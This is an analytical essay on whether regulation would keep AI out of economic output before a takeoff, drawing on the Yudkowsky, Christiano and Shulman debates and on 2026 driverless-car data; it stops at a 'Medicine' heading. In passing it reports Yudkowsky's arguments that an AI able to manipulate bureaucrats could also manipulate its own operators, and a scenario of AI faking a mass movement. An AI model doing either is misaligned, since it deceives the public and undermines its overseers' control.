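Yudkowsky's argument would still have a gap if some AI could get past the rules without being able to kill everyone. The economy could then grow rapidly for years before the danger arrived. He thought no such AI would exist, or at least not for long. In his view, an AI that could transform the world quickly "against human bureaucratic resistance" would have to be so intelligent that it would improve itself without limit if developers failed to keep it under control.

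He used driverless cars to show why. He thought the technology behind AGI would probably be good enough to drive a car, but it would also have to be good at manipulating the minds of bureaucrats to get those cars on the roads. Yudkowsky considered manipulating people the most dangerous skill to give an AI that its makers still hope to correct. Careful developers would leave it out, so their cars would stay off the roads. If careless developers included it, their AI could also manipulate its own operators.

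He added that developers with any sense wouldn't use such an AI merely to transform the economy. They would hold it back until they could also use it to stop somebody else's AI from ending the world.

Yudkowsky himself supplied the most awkward case for this part of his argument. He imagined a group using an advanced language model on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few developed countries to open their borders and permit more housing. World GDP then doubles over four years, and real AGI arrives only after that. He presented this as science fiction and responded to it with "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." But the AI in this story, which he describes as relatively crude, gets the rules changed without being able to override anyone, and takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Later that night, he said that 10% growth in a single year seemed "genuinely hard" unless somebody used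 AI to fake a mass movement for housing reform.

In the second conversation, Yudkowsky expects the economy to make little use of AIs at the level of chimpanzees, then of village idiots, and then of AIs that resemble "weird immigrants". There may be a strange period of three months or two years when half-genius systems exist, "but they will still not be allowed to build houses". After that, he expects AGI to start an economy of its own. Measured output stays close to its trend until there are no people left.

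### Stopping growth, delaying it or reducing it

Someone who says that regulation will keep AI out of GDP could mean three things:

- Barriers stop the growth. However good AI becomes, output stays on trend for as long as people make the rules.
- Barriers delay the growth. AI would eventually raise output a great deal, but AI that can override people comes first.
- Barriers reduce the growth. Output accelerates because of AI, though less than it would if everyone could use AI freely.

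Delay is all that Yudkowsky needs. Let *G* be the number of years between the first AI that could double the economy if people used it freely and the first AI that could override them. Let *L* be the deployment lag. If output takes four years to double once people have adopted the AI, takeoff is slow only if

*G* ≥ *L* + 4.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument through an imaginary dialogue in Yudkowsky and Christiano. His opponent, Simplicio, proposes an AI that wins mass adoption in one year and doubles the world economy in the next four, so this AI has to appear five years before the one that ends the world. Yudkowsky asks what kind of AI this would be, and why nobody built a fully human-level one during those five years.

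Barriers to adoption change whether takeoff is slow or fast only when the gap is longer than four years but shorter than four years plus the lag. With a lag of ten years and a gap of twenty, output finishes doubling in year fourteen and takeoff is slow. If the gap is eight years instead, takeoff is fast, though it would have been slow if people had adopted the AI at once. A gap of two years is too short for a four-year doubling even with no regulation. If the gap is five years, any lag of more than a year makes takeoff fast, and large organisations often take more than a year just to replace their accounting software.

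This model ignores that some sectors would adopt AI sooner than others, and that output might double in less than four years once growth took off. But it shows how much the objection depends on the length of the gap. The barriers would make no difference if the gap were very long, because they wouldn't last long enough, or if it were very short, because they wouldn't be needed. Yudkowsky leaned towards a short gap. He expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, and he saw nothing to stop a rival company from building a more general AI while the economy was still absorbing the last one.

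Most of his remarks fit the delay version. He thought ten years was enough for driverless cars to win approval in many countries. If the world lasted until 2035, he could imagine neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. His view didn't rule out AI producing 10% growth if AGI took long enough to arrive. He also expected the company that ends the world to have technology good enough for a true self-driving car, but he expected the world to end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

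Slow adoption keeps AI out of output only if the barriers slow the use of AI more than they slow AI research. If they slowed both equally, stronger AI would also take longer to arrive, and output might still have time to double. In 2021 it was reasonable to assume that the barriers would mainly slow use, because a laboratory could train a stronger model without anyone's permission, while a company needed permission to sell a medical device. Christiano agreed with part of this reasoning. He thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. But he didn't expect people to hold back in this way.

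If barriers only reduce growth, whether takeoff counts as slow depends on how much they reduce it. Suppose free use of AI would make output grow by 25% a year, which is enough for a four-year doubling. If barriers cut growth to 12%, doubling takes about six years, so there is no four-year doubling before the end and takeoff counts as fast, even though 12% is well above trend. Yudkowsky's prediction that growth would stay around 5% is therefore considerably stronger than his argument about the doubling test requires. Growth of 8% or 10% would be evidence against that prediction but wouldn't settle the test.

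### The same AI under different laws

Yudkowsky thought that in a world with open borders and no laws restricting the supply of housing or medical care, the economy might do roughly what Christiano expected. He found it "very plausible" that this world's GDP would double before AGI hit it really hard.

He explained the difference with driverless cars that can handle 99% of situations. He said they are economically almost worthless on our roads because a human still has to be at the wheel for the remaining 1%. But a developer could build a new city, fenced and gated to keep out all other cars. The 99% cars would work there, and the city would gain a great deal from them. In his imagined world, people started building such cities five years ago and finished six months later. In our world, he thought, nobody can get permission to build new cities.

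The same technology can therefore add far more to output in one world than in another. This is the clearest statement of what Yudkowsky thought the rules were preventing. It also suggests that part of what people call AI's immaturity is really a refusal to rearrange anything around it. Factories had to change their layout to get much out of electric motors, and a fenced city applies the same idea on a larger scale.

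Yudkowsky said that output in the freer world might double, "albeit maybe not in 4 years", so he wasn't conceding that it would pass Christiano's test. Short gaps between AI systems could still make takeoff fast there. He also believed that open borders and new housing could double output on their own, so the freer world would grow quickly even without AI. We could therefore infer from a doubling that the laws matter, but not how much of AI's contribution they block.

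### Dourado's argument about the largest sectors

The economist Eli Dourado later made a similar case without Yudkowsky's assumptions about superintelligence. In his 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, he asks what would happen if AI changed "everything except the economy". He begins with Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which he thinks is still true. Apart from a spurt between 1995 and 2005, he says, growth in total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) has been dismal, despite the internet and the smartphone.

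Because only large sectors can move total output, Yudkowsky goes through the economy one sector at a time and asks what is holding each one back.

- In housing, land-use policy drives up costs in the big cities. Dourado had expected the internet to break the hold of American estate agents, but in 2023 they were still taking nearly 6% of most sale prices. He is sceptical that expensive robots will make construction much cheaper.
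- In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line on American soil can expect years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. AI could help to design turbines and discover battery materials, but it wouldn't remove those obstacles.
- In transport, the US government had opposed taking even one person off the crews of cargo trains, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years.
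- In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly, he says, because of dysfunction in the industry.

The media is the only industry that Dourado is sure AI will disrupt, because nobody there needs an environmental review and the US constitution protects free expression. But he puts the media at perhaps 2% of global GDP, so even doubling the value of what it produces would add only about 2% to output. He also doubts that people want much more media. He had two television channels as a child in Portugal and guesses that he now has access to a million times as much material, but another millionfold increase might not change his life at all.

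Dourado makes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky, writing that unless people do the political work of reform, stagnation will continue "no matter how good AI models get". The more capable the AI is, the harder it becomes to believe that barriers would stop growth altogether. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work could also draft planning applications, run trials more cheaply and organise campaigns to change the law. Yudkowsky avoids this problem because his argument requires the barriers to hold only until AI becomes dangerous.

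Some of Dourado's examples also count against Yudkowsky's claim that all rich countries make the same mistakes. He says that subway and urban transit costs are uniquely high in English-speaking countries, and he complains that the United States can't build high-speed rail, which France and Japan built decades ago. His evidence is mostly American, and it supports the claim that barriers can hold back one large economy much better than the claim that they will hold back every economy at once.

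Dourado admits he could be wrong. As a teenager he watched an early online video at about one frame per second and decided the technology would never work. But he points out that he would have been right if he had said only that online video wouldn't contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

A sector's present size doesn't permanently limit what it can add, however. In *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter estimates that even if all of Dourado's big sectors stayed stagnant, semiconductors alone could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040 if they grew 30% a year, or by about 2030 if they grew 100% a year. An industry with 2% of world output that doubled every year would be as large as the rest of the economy in under six years, provided it had enough energy, materials and customers. Christiano had already given Yudkowsky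 a list of industries he thought could grow like this, including semiconductors, solar panels, robots and mining equipment.

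## Christiano's and Shulman's replies, sector by sector

Christiano and Shulman both answered the objection about regulation by pointing to parts of the economy where companies can use AI without special permission. Christiano listed a few industries and made an argument about countries, while Shulman went through most of the American economy.

### What Christiano thought AI would build

When Yudkowsky asked what AI was supposed to build, given the rules on aircraft, medicine and houses, Christiano answered with factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He added that "factories" covers a thousand different things, and also listed computers and the hundred other things that go into a data centre.

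The two men were thinking of different customers. Regulators of housing, medicine and aviation exist largely to protect the families and passengers who use them, or their neighbours. Firms mostly sell robots, chips and mining equipment to other firms, usually with far less official approval. These goods still count towards world output, because national accounts treat a machine that a firm buys and keeps as investment, which is a final use. Most items on Christiano's list also help produce one another, since robots can build factories, factories can build robots and solar panels, and the panels can power both. An economy could grow fast for some years by building equipment like this, even if people's homes and hospitals stayed much the same.

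Christiano didn't think this required many people to change how they work. He put Google at about 1% of the US economy and imagined it and its peers growing to 10–20%. He expected steel production to stay flat, or perhaps fall as manufacturers switched capacity to computers. So Yudkowsky didn't weaken this view much by pointing out that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on steel or housing. But Christiano's scenario falls short of a doubling. If those companies went from 5% of American output to 20% while the rest of the economy stayed the same size, total output would rise by only about 19%.

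Several items on the list also face the approval delays that Dourado described. No matter how quickly an American company makes solar panels and cable, it can still wait years for approval to install them.

Christiano thought some jurisdictions might refuse to build things, but called this "kind of improbable as a prediction for the whole world". He suggested that he and Yudkowsky might make shorter-term predictions about it. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries all reject open borders and regulate in similar ways.

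The rejection of open borders shows that every rich country can turn down an enormous gain at once. But governments compete for factories and often subsidise them, while none competes for unlimited immigration. One large permissive country could also supply the world with chips and machinery from its robot factories, tariffs permitting, but it couldn't relieve a housing shortage in London. Yudkowsky's objection therefore requires regulation to be much more uniform across countries for Christiano's industries than for his own examples.

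### Shulman's survey

Shulman took up the question later that month. "I do not buy the 'regulation strangles all big GDP boosts' story," he wrote in the transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021). He went through a table of GDP by industry from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles the national accounts. With past automation in mind, he looked for areas where companies could use AI on a large scale without facing heavy regulation.

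| Sector | Shulman's size for the US, 2021 | Why he thought AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | trillions of dollars | Robotic factories are legal and already exist, and new ones go to friendly jurisdictions |
| Farming and food processing | no figure | The law allows software to control the machinery |
| Warehouses and logistics | hundreds of billions | Regulation is light, and Amazon already uses many robots |
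| Driving | hundreds of billions | Tesla may offer its Autopilot, and regulators are keen to allow cars with human-like accident rates |
| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | around a trillion | AI may mostly take orders and track stock, which is worth hundreds of billions |
| Software | close to half a trillion | Almost nothing regulates how companies write it |
| Finance | over a trillion | There is room for AI in sales and management |
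| Sales and marketing | "big" | Fairly unregulated |
| Health care and law | no figure | A licensed person can pass on the machine's advice |
| Construction | hundreds of billions | Builders can profit from doing permitted work more efficiently |

In 2021, Shulman thought the main obstacle in several of these sectors was technical. He said Tesla had dropped plans for more fully robotic factories because robots couldn't do enough of the tasks cheaply. Amazon's warehouses needed better robotics software, he said, and Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, did not yet seem to match human drivers' accident rates. If he was right, better AI would remove the obstacle directly.

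He replies that regulation in health care and law can limit how many people may practise without limiting how much each of them gets done. Suppose a doctor spends twenty minutes on each patient, and AI cuts this to five by taking the history, proposing a diagnosis and writing the notes. The doctor can then see four times as many patients. After that, better AI can raise output only by shortening the remaining five minutes, so licensing still limits output, but at a much higher level than today.

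The case for construction is weaker. Where planning rules cap the number of houses, more efficient builders only free up labour for other work.

Shulman's boldest claim was that "legions of super charismatic chatbots" would be enough to more than double GDP. They could sell things, coach manual workers through jobs that normally take more skill, and do much of the other work on his list. He thought GDP would more than double even with strong Baumol effects (as some goods become cheap, spending shifts towards the ones whose production hasn't improved), but he gave no calculation.

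The sectors he gives figures for total roughly $5–8 trillion, or about a quarter to a third of an economy that then produced about $22 trillion a year. If AI made all the work in a third of the economy free and every product still needed the same mix of steps, output would rise by 50% rather than double. For output to double, AI would have to get well into the sectors without figures, or the parts of the economy open to AI would have to expand far beyond their present size.

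The survey also addresses legal barriers better than reluctance to adopt new technology, which Yudkowsky had blamed too. A hospital or a bank can take years to adopt software that is already legal. One commenter on the transcript adds that governments may leave a field alone only while AI is bad at it, and regulate it once computers are close to making it much more efficient. The commenter wasn't sure how often this happens and doubted that it explains housing. If it does happen, a list of sectors that were lightly regulated in 2021 is a poor guide to which ones will stay that way.

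### The sizes against newer figures

Shulman's dollar figures are now too low, mainly because of inflation. Compounding the quarterly rates in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) shows that American GDP rose by about 30% at current prices between the third quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, but by only about 11% after inflation. A software industry that kept its share of the economy would have grown from about $500 billion to $650 billion.

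Each sector's share of GDP matters more here than its dollar output. An industry's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate, so we can estimate the share by dividing the contribution by the growth rate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) reports that private goods-producing industries grew at an annual rate of 4.5% in the first quarter of 2026. Their contributions add up to 0.70 percentage points, which makes them about 16% of the economy. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 also give 16%, with private services at about 72% and government at roughly a tenth.

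Manufacturing, construction, mining and farming make up that 16%. With American GDP a little over $30 trillion, they total about $5 trillion, which fits Shulman's "trillions" for manufacturing. Some of his other entries aren't listed separately in the accounts. Driving and sales are jobs in almost every industry, so a supermarket's lorry driver falls under two rows of his table, which is another reason to treat the total as rough.

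Information, the industry group that includes software publishing, added more to growth than any other private group in both quarters (0.56 points, then 0.69). This is consistent with AI raising output first where regulation is light, but it is weak evidence because quarterly figures vary a lot and reflect everything that affects an industry, not just AI. Retail, for example, went from adding 0.45 points to subtracting 0.47 over the same half-year.

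### How fast the open sectors would have to grow

Call a sector closed if law or custom blocks large-scale use of AI there, and open if it doesn't. Suppose closed sectors make up a share *c* of output and keep growing at 3% a year. For total output to double in four years, the open sectors have to grow at a yearly rate *g* such that

*c* × 1.03⁴ + (1 − *c*) × (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2.

| Closed share of the economy | Growth the open sectors need each year | How many times larger they become | Their share of output after four years |
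|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19% | 2.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 2.9 | 72% |
| 80% | 53% | 5.5 | 55% |
| 90% | 77% | 9.9 | 49% |

Closing half the economy to AI raises the growth rate required of the other half from 19% to 30%. That is a large increase, but much smaller than one might guess, because the open half soon outgrows the closed half, whose share of the economy shrinks every year. Even if the closed half stopped growing altogether, the open half would need to grow at only 32%.

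If AI could enter only the sectors whose sizes Shulman gave, those sectors would have to grow by roughly 40–47% a year for the whole economy to double in four years. That is just below the 50% that Christiano thought very powerful AI might bring. If AI could enter only goods production, and the rest of the world looked like the United States, goods production would have to grow by about 60% a year. So regulation can't prevent a four-year doubling just by keeping AI out of hospitals, schools and housing. Either regulation has to cover most of the economy, or AI has to be too weak to make the open sectors grow at these rates. No large economy has ever sustained such growth, so the second possibility deserves at least as much attention as the first.

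The calculation is optimistic in a few ways:

- It has the open sectors growing at full speed from the first year. If an open half grew by 10%, 20% and 40% in the first three years, it would need 56% in the fourth.
- It treats open and closed sectors as independent. A chip factory is in an open sector, but it needs land, a building permit and a grid connection.
- It assumes that someone wants ten times as much of whatever the open sectors make, and that the extra units keep their value in the statistics as they become cheaper.

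It could also be too pessimistic, because closed sectors don't have to stay at 3%. Hospitals can buy cheaper equipment from open sectors, and doctors can use AI under their own licences. A government might open a sector once it sees what the others are doing. The commenter worries that open sectors could just as well become closed.

### The vaccine factories

Yudkowsky responded to the survey with a parody that applied the same style of reasoning to early 2020, as if he didn't know what came next. He argued that because the world has many regulatory regimes, some country would let companies build mRNA vaccine factories well before the American drug regulator approved a vaccine. The companies would sell doses to individuals, or to countries like Israel that would pay high prices. The results would show that the vaccines worked, and rich countries would stop all regulating alike. Trump, who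 already distrusted the regulator, would override it if it got in the way of testing.

This is at least as much a parody of Christiano's argument about jurisdictions. Yudkowsky's point was that the sensible thing didn't happen in the pandemic, even with many governments, desperate customers and a technology that worked.

Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of sectors, so they are a poor guide to warehouses. Even in pharmaceuticals, he said, start-ups were using AI to design drugs without meeting any regulatory barrier. He thought regulators' improvement on their normal behaviour had been dramatic, "although abysmal relative to what would be reasonable", and that the parody required an even larger one. He admitted losing an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic under Trump, but said he had also bet correctly that vaccine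 approval and deployment would be faster than ever before.

Readers disagreed about that last claim. One pointed out that a vaccine took about five months in the 1957 influenza pandemic, compared with about eleven for Covid-19. Another answered that influenza vaccines are a special case, and cited a survey of other important vaccines in which none had gone from research to distribution in under a year. The fastest, the rabies vaccine, took four years in the 1880s. A third estimated that the quickest countries had Covid vaccines in about ten months, and that immediate approval would have cut this to about three.

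If those estimates are roughly right, waiting for approval more than tripled the delay in an emergency when almost everyone wanted the product, which supports Yudkowsky. But the whole process took months instead of the usual years, so deployment lag can shrink a great deal when demand is high enough, as Christiano's argument requires. However, this lag shrank because governments and companies hurried, while Christiano argued that better AI would shorten it.

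### Does folly take a percentage or set a ceiling?

Yudkowsky said he might find this way of thinking more reasonable if Shulman wrote out a typical concrete scenario, full of the kinds of disasters found in history books and recent news. He thought Shulman's description of the economy looked like "an endless list of cheerfully optimistic ingredients", and that Shulman hadn't specified how much disaster to include or how long the process would take.

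Shulman answered that the data on past GDP growth and AI progress already include "a normal rate of insanity and screwups". His examples included the failure to scale up neural networks over the previous decade as far as money allowed, and hostility to AI that came from social media's role in politics. Yudkowsky added that nobody anywhere had built his fenced cities for driverless cars. Shulman agreed that stupidity holds new technologies back, but said that AI would be incredibly powerful, and "after a historically typical haircut it's still a lot bigger."

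A haircut removes a percentage of the growth that AI would otherwise add. Suppose some AI would add 10 percentage points to annual growth in a sensible world, and ordinary folly wastes 70% of that. The real world gets 3 points. If a later AI would add 60 points in the sensible world, it adds 18 in the real one, and total growth goes above 20%, enough for a four-year doubling. But if a planning authority approves only a fixed number of houses, the later AI adds no more houses than the earlier one did. Yudkowsky was describing fixed limits like this one.

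I suspect both men are right about different sectors. Sloppy management in a warehouse wastes some fraction of what better robots could do, while a licensing rule or a building ban can cap the gain. The share of the economy closed off by such rules therefore matters more than how badly people manage things in general.

History also supports Shulman's discount for mistakes, but not the growth forecast he applies it to. World output has grown modestly with the usual mistakes included, and Yudkowsky expected that to continue. Shulman forecasts faster growth because of his view of what AI will be able to do, so the normal rate of mistakes won't persuade someone who doubts that view.

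On 22 September, Cotra asked what Yudkowsky made of the same argument, that extrapolating a trend automatically includes the world's stupidity because stupid decisions helped produce the trend. Later in that conversation, which had turned to language models, he said that in his view graphs are fragile and "just break down one day". He said home computers got much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020, however people redrew the charts. Shulman also expected trends to break, more so further into the future. Neither connected this to GDP, but it bears on the haircut, since a discount learned from older technologies might not hold for a technology that threatens most people's jobs.

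### Amazon, translation and companions

Yudkowsky wondered how much difference automating all of Amazon's logistics at once would make, since Amazon couldn't ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fell tenfold. Shulman replied that Amazon had increased its sales faster than it had lowered its logistics costs, and still had plenty of market share to gain.

Yudkowsky seems right about the tenfold increase. If warehousing is a tenth of what a customer pays, cutting its cost tenfold makes the parcel only 9% cheaper. Taking customers from another shop also doesn't raise output by itself. Output rises when the staff and buildings no longer needed there start producing something else, which can take years.

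Yudkowsky himself suggested translation as a sector where AI might have a large economic effect. He had been expecting good universal translators since GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and was still waiting. Shulman estimated that the translation industry was worth tens of billions of dollars and English teaching more. He thought seamless translation would create hundreds of billions in value each year, for example by making it easier to outsource work abroad. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be shocked if the next generation of models could translate that well and many people used them. He would be much more impressed if this significantly increased labour mobility and raised world GDP, but he didn't think this was more likely than not.

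Even if Shulman were right on both points, the doubling test would barely be affected. Half a trillion dollars is about 0.5% of world output, so doubling output would take two hundred gains of that size. Disputes about single products can show whether people tend to use new technology well, but doubling output requires AI that can do many kinds of work.

Shulman also objected to Yudkowsky's preferred example of a lightly regulated business, AI companions. He said that Hollywood and video games are each much bigger than anime, and that software and the logistics of Amazon and Walmart are bigger still. He called it misleading to pick an example more than ten times too small when the obvious comparison was the big technology companies multiplied by ten. Those companies were already putting AI into their own products and internal processes, where regulation didn't stop them.

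Yudkowsky replied that it seemed too optimistic to expect people to use the technology as a sane person would hope. He could believe that companies would replace customer service they already hated and had outsourced, "with a further drop in quality". He could also imagine enormous use of AI chips in a world that stays "economically sad", because the profitable uses might be at the fringes of the economy and not feed back into production. Better video games, for example, don't help anyone build factories. The distinction between uses that feed back into production and uses that don't is fair, and it makes Christiano's list of machines and power equipment harder for Yudkowsky to dismiss than Shulman's chatbots and entertainment.

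### Less than a year after human-level AI

Shulman disagreed with Yudkowsky about the economy but not about the eventual outcome. When Yudkowsky said that talk of "incredibly powerful tech" sounded like a belief in a long wait, Shulman said no. He thought AI with broadly human-level general intelligence would lead, in less than a year, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, or to the end of the world. But he expected AI to produce "tons of economic value" before then. Earlier AI would be worse at general reasoning but would have advantages no person has, such as a huge amount of experience.

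He also expected the economic effects to accelerate, because later AI would be better at managing its own deployment and would depend less on people to do the parts of a job it couldn't. Christiano gave a similar answer about deployment lag.

The two views still require different things of AI, because AI could add a lot of value before the explosion without producing a slow takeoff. If less than a year separates human-level AI from the explosion, AI below human level has to produce nearly all of any four-year doubling. Growth of 5%, 12%, 25% and 45% in successive years would be just enough to double output. Growth of 4%, 6%, 10% and 20% would be the most dramatic acceleration in modern economic history, but output would rise by only 45%, so an explosion in the fifth year would still count as a fast takeoff.

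Shulman didn't commit himself to the doubling test here. Yudkowsky asked what he could observe, before GDP had clearly broken upwards, that would make him admit he was living in Yudkowsky's world. Shulman replied, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's." He also said that output might be held back in the last stretch because much of the available effort will go into the intelligence explosion. AI will be able to do so much by then that the pay of AI and hardware researchers will be extremely high. Before that, he said, the weaknesses that prevent AI from fully automating AI research will also limit it in other sectors.

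Yudkowsky said his view allowed for "weirdly powerful" things a couple of years before the end but didn't require them. He found the prediction of a great economic boom too specific. The three men are closer on this point than the argument about regulation suggests. A difference of two or three years in the gap would matter as much as whether Amazon can automate its warehouses.

### Later views on regulation and explosive growth

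Two years later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), reviewed the arguments over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They considered nine objections, including regulation, and tentatively judged most unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted. One question they left open was how strongly governments would respond to AI, so they were more cautious on this point than either Shulman or Yudkowsky.

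Shulman returned to the subject in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Wiblin asked why growth had been flat or falling for fifty years if computers were leading up to an economic explosion. Shulman answered mostly in terms of what computers could do, and gave regulators no role. Computers, he said, had taken over only a small portion of the tasks in the economy. Doing billions of times more arithmetic brings diminishing returns when nothing else keeps up, whereas doubling the number of people adds every kind of labour at once.

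He estimates that when computing power doubled in the past, the computer industry's revenue rose by only about a fifth of a doubling. If AI becomes able to replace people across most tasks, he expects each doubling of computing power to bring at least one doubling of revenue. Until recently, the world also had very little computing power compared with its human brains. He reckons that an H100, an AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, does about as much computation as a human brain, so ten million new chips a year would add the equivalent of ten million brains to a world that already has eight billion. If he is right, the lack of an AI boom so far is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's barriers, because there was little AI for them to hold back.

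Shulman considered restrictions on building a significant cost. In New York and San Francisco, he said, laws that basically ban construction have pushed house prices to several times the cost of building. But he didn't think this would prevent explosive construction after AGI, because China and Dubai build whole cities very quickly, and places that allow building do more of it when the payoff is higher.

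He has a very large payoff in mind. An AI that did $100 worth of work an hour, around the clock, would produce nearly $900,000 of labour a year. If it needed only as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, its electricity would cost a fraction of a cent an hour. According to the interview's introduction, this means that a country whose government delays risks being outpaced, and eventually disempowered, by rivals whose economies become ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as large as its own.

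Competition between economies is a reason to doubt that barriers could last forever, but it takes time to work. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. After one year the first is only 26% larger, and a tenfold lead takes about ten years. If the first doubles every year, a tenfold lead takes about three and a half years. A government that responds only when it has visibly fallen behind could easily respond too late for the doubling test, especially if the time between useful AI and uncontrollable AI is as short as Yudkowsky and Shulman expect. Competition is therefore a stronger objection to Dourado's claim that stagnation could continue however good AI becomes than to Yudkowsky's claim that growth will come too late.

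Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts study of past doublings, now proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and spread its use widely. GDP could still double every year under this "slowdown", according to the summary of his view in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This is nearly the opposite of the situation Yudkowsky described in 2021. A slowdown would give the economy more time to use existing AI, so strict regulation of AI research could make a slow takeoff more likely.

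## How much of the delay is regulation: evidence from four sectors

An AI that could do a job may go unused because the law forbids it, because it makes too many mistakes, or because the people who would use it haven't changed how they work. Yudkowsky's objection depends on a delay that better AI won't shorten until the AI can ignore everyone. A legal ban can cause such a delay. Unreliability is different, since better AI largely means more reliable AI. Slow organisations are harder to classify, because Yudkowsky expected them to stay slow while Christiano expected later AI to do more of the reorganising for them.

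These causes usually come mixed together, but the mix differs a great deal between driverless cars, medicine, software and data centres.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week by March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). That is a doubling every six or seven months. In February, Waymo (2026) said it was on track for more than a million a week by the end of the year. In September it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

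Some places allowed driverless cars long before the cars were ready. Nevada became the first American state to allow them on public roads in June 2011, which Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026) notes was years before the technology really existed. Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, in Phoenix. In October 2026, fifteen years after Nevada allowed the cars, Waymo described its service area in Las Vegas as 24 square miles. Nevada's law can't explain much of that delay.

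In New York City, by contrast, the obstacle is political rather than technical, according to Popa (2026). *New York City has defeated Waymo* calls the city the country's largest and most lucrative ride-hailing market. The mayor, the taxi lobby and the labour unions all oppose driverless taxis, and Waymo may test cars there only with a trained specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026 the governor proposed legalising commercial pilots everywhere else in the state, but she withdrew the plan a month later because the legislature didn't support it (Fox News, *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan*).

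In Massachusetts, the governor's office also dropped a clause in an economic development bill that would have legalised driverless taxis, after a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers objected (Wilkins 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Chicago and Washington hadn't legalised the cars by October either. One Washington councillor was promoting a bill to cap each operator at 200 vehicles and delay commercial service until 2028, but the incoming mayor opposed even this bill because the city faced a jobs crisis.

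Better driving doesn't address this kind of opposition. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, according to its own analysis, which covers only five metropolitan areas where the cars already run. But New York's taxi drivers would have more to fear from an excellent driverless car than from a bad one. This fits the worry of the commenter on Shulman's survey that governments might leave a field alone only while AI is bad at it. So does Nevada's decision to welcome driverless cars when they threatened nobody's job.

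On freeways, reliability and permission can be hard to separate as causes of delay. In June 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones or between the cones of closed lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months and began returning them at the end of July. From 1 October, 11 more vehicles entered closed lanes, three of them on 9 November, three days after Waymo had tightened its operating limits to prevent this.

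California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*), although the order applied only in California. The new recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars kept making a mistake that endangers road workers, even if one could call the regulator overcautious because nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. Fixing that mistake would remove the regulator's reason for the ban. Federal investigators are looking into a comparable failure, in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. Most of these cases came after the company said it had fixed the problem.

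On ordinary Californian streets, permission doesn't seem to be the tightest limit on Waymo's service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, that Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the peak in April. The cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. The regulator approved an expansion covering 18 counties in mid-August, and Waymo said it would roll the service out gradually.

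If regulators were all that held the service back, Waymo's existing cars would probably be full. Hubbard suggests that the empty miles may have arisen because the fleet grew faster than demand, because Waymo was positioning cars for new areas, or because the freeway pause left cars badly distributed. The service is also still tiny. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, while people drive more than 300 billion miles a year in the state. At that rate, Waymo accounts for less than one mile in 2,000, even in the state where it is busiest.

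Yudkowsky thought that cars that could handle 99% of situations were almost worthless while a human had to sit at the wheel. Waymo moved the human to a remote office, which was cheaper than his fenced city. Its staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per hundred rides. An ordinance before the Minneapolis city council would undo the saving by requiring a paid human monitor in every car.

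Driverless cars support Yudkowsky's claim that law can block a useful technology, even after the technical problem is solved. They count against his claim that the barriers are much the same everywhere. By October 2026, Waymo was running in 15 American cities while New York and Boston stayed closed to it, under the same federal government and with the same cars. Waymo also got its cars onto the roads without using AI to manipulate bureaucrats, the dangerous skill Yudkowsky thought would be needed. But the process took so long that it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects only a few years between useful AI and uncontrollable AI. Waymo's plans abroad are similarly slow, with the first riders in Toronto planned for 2028.

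### Medicine

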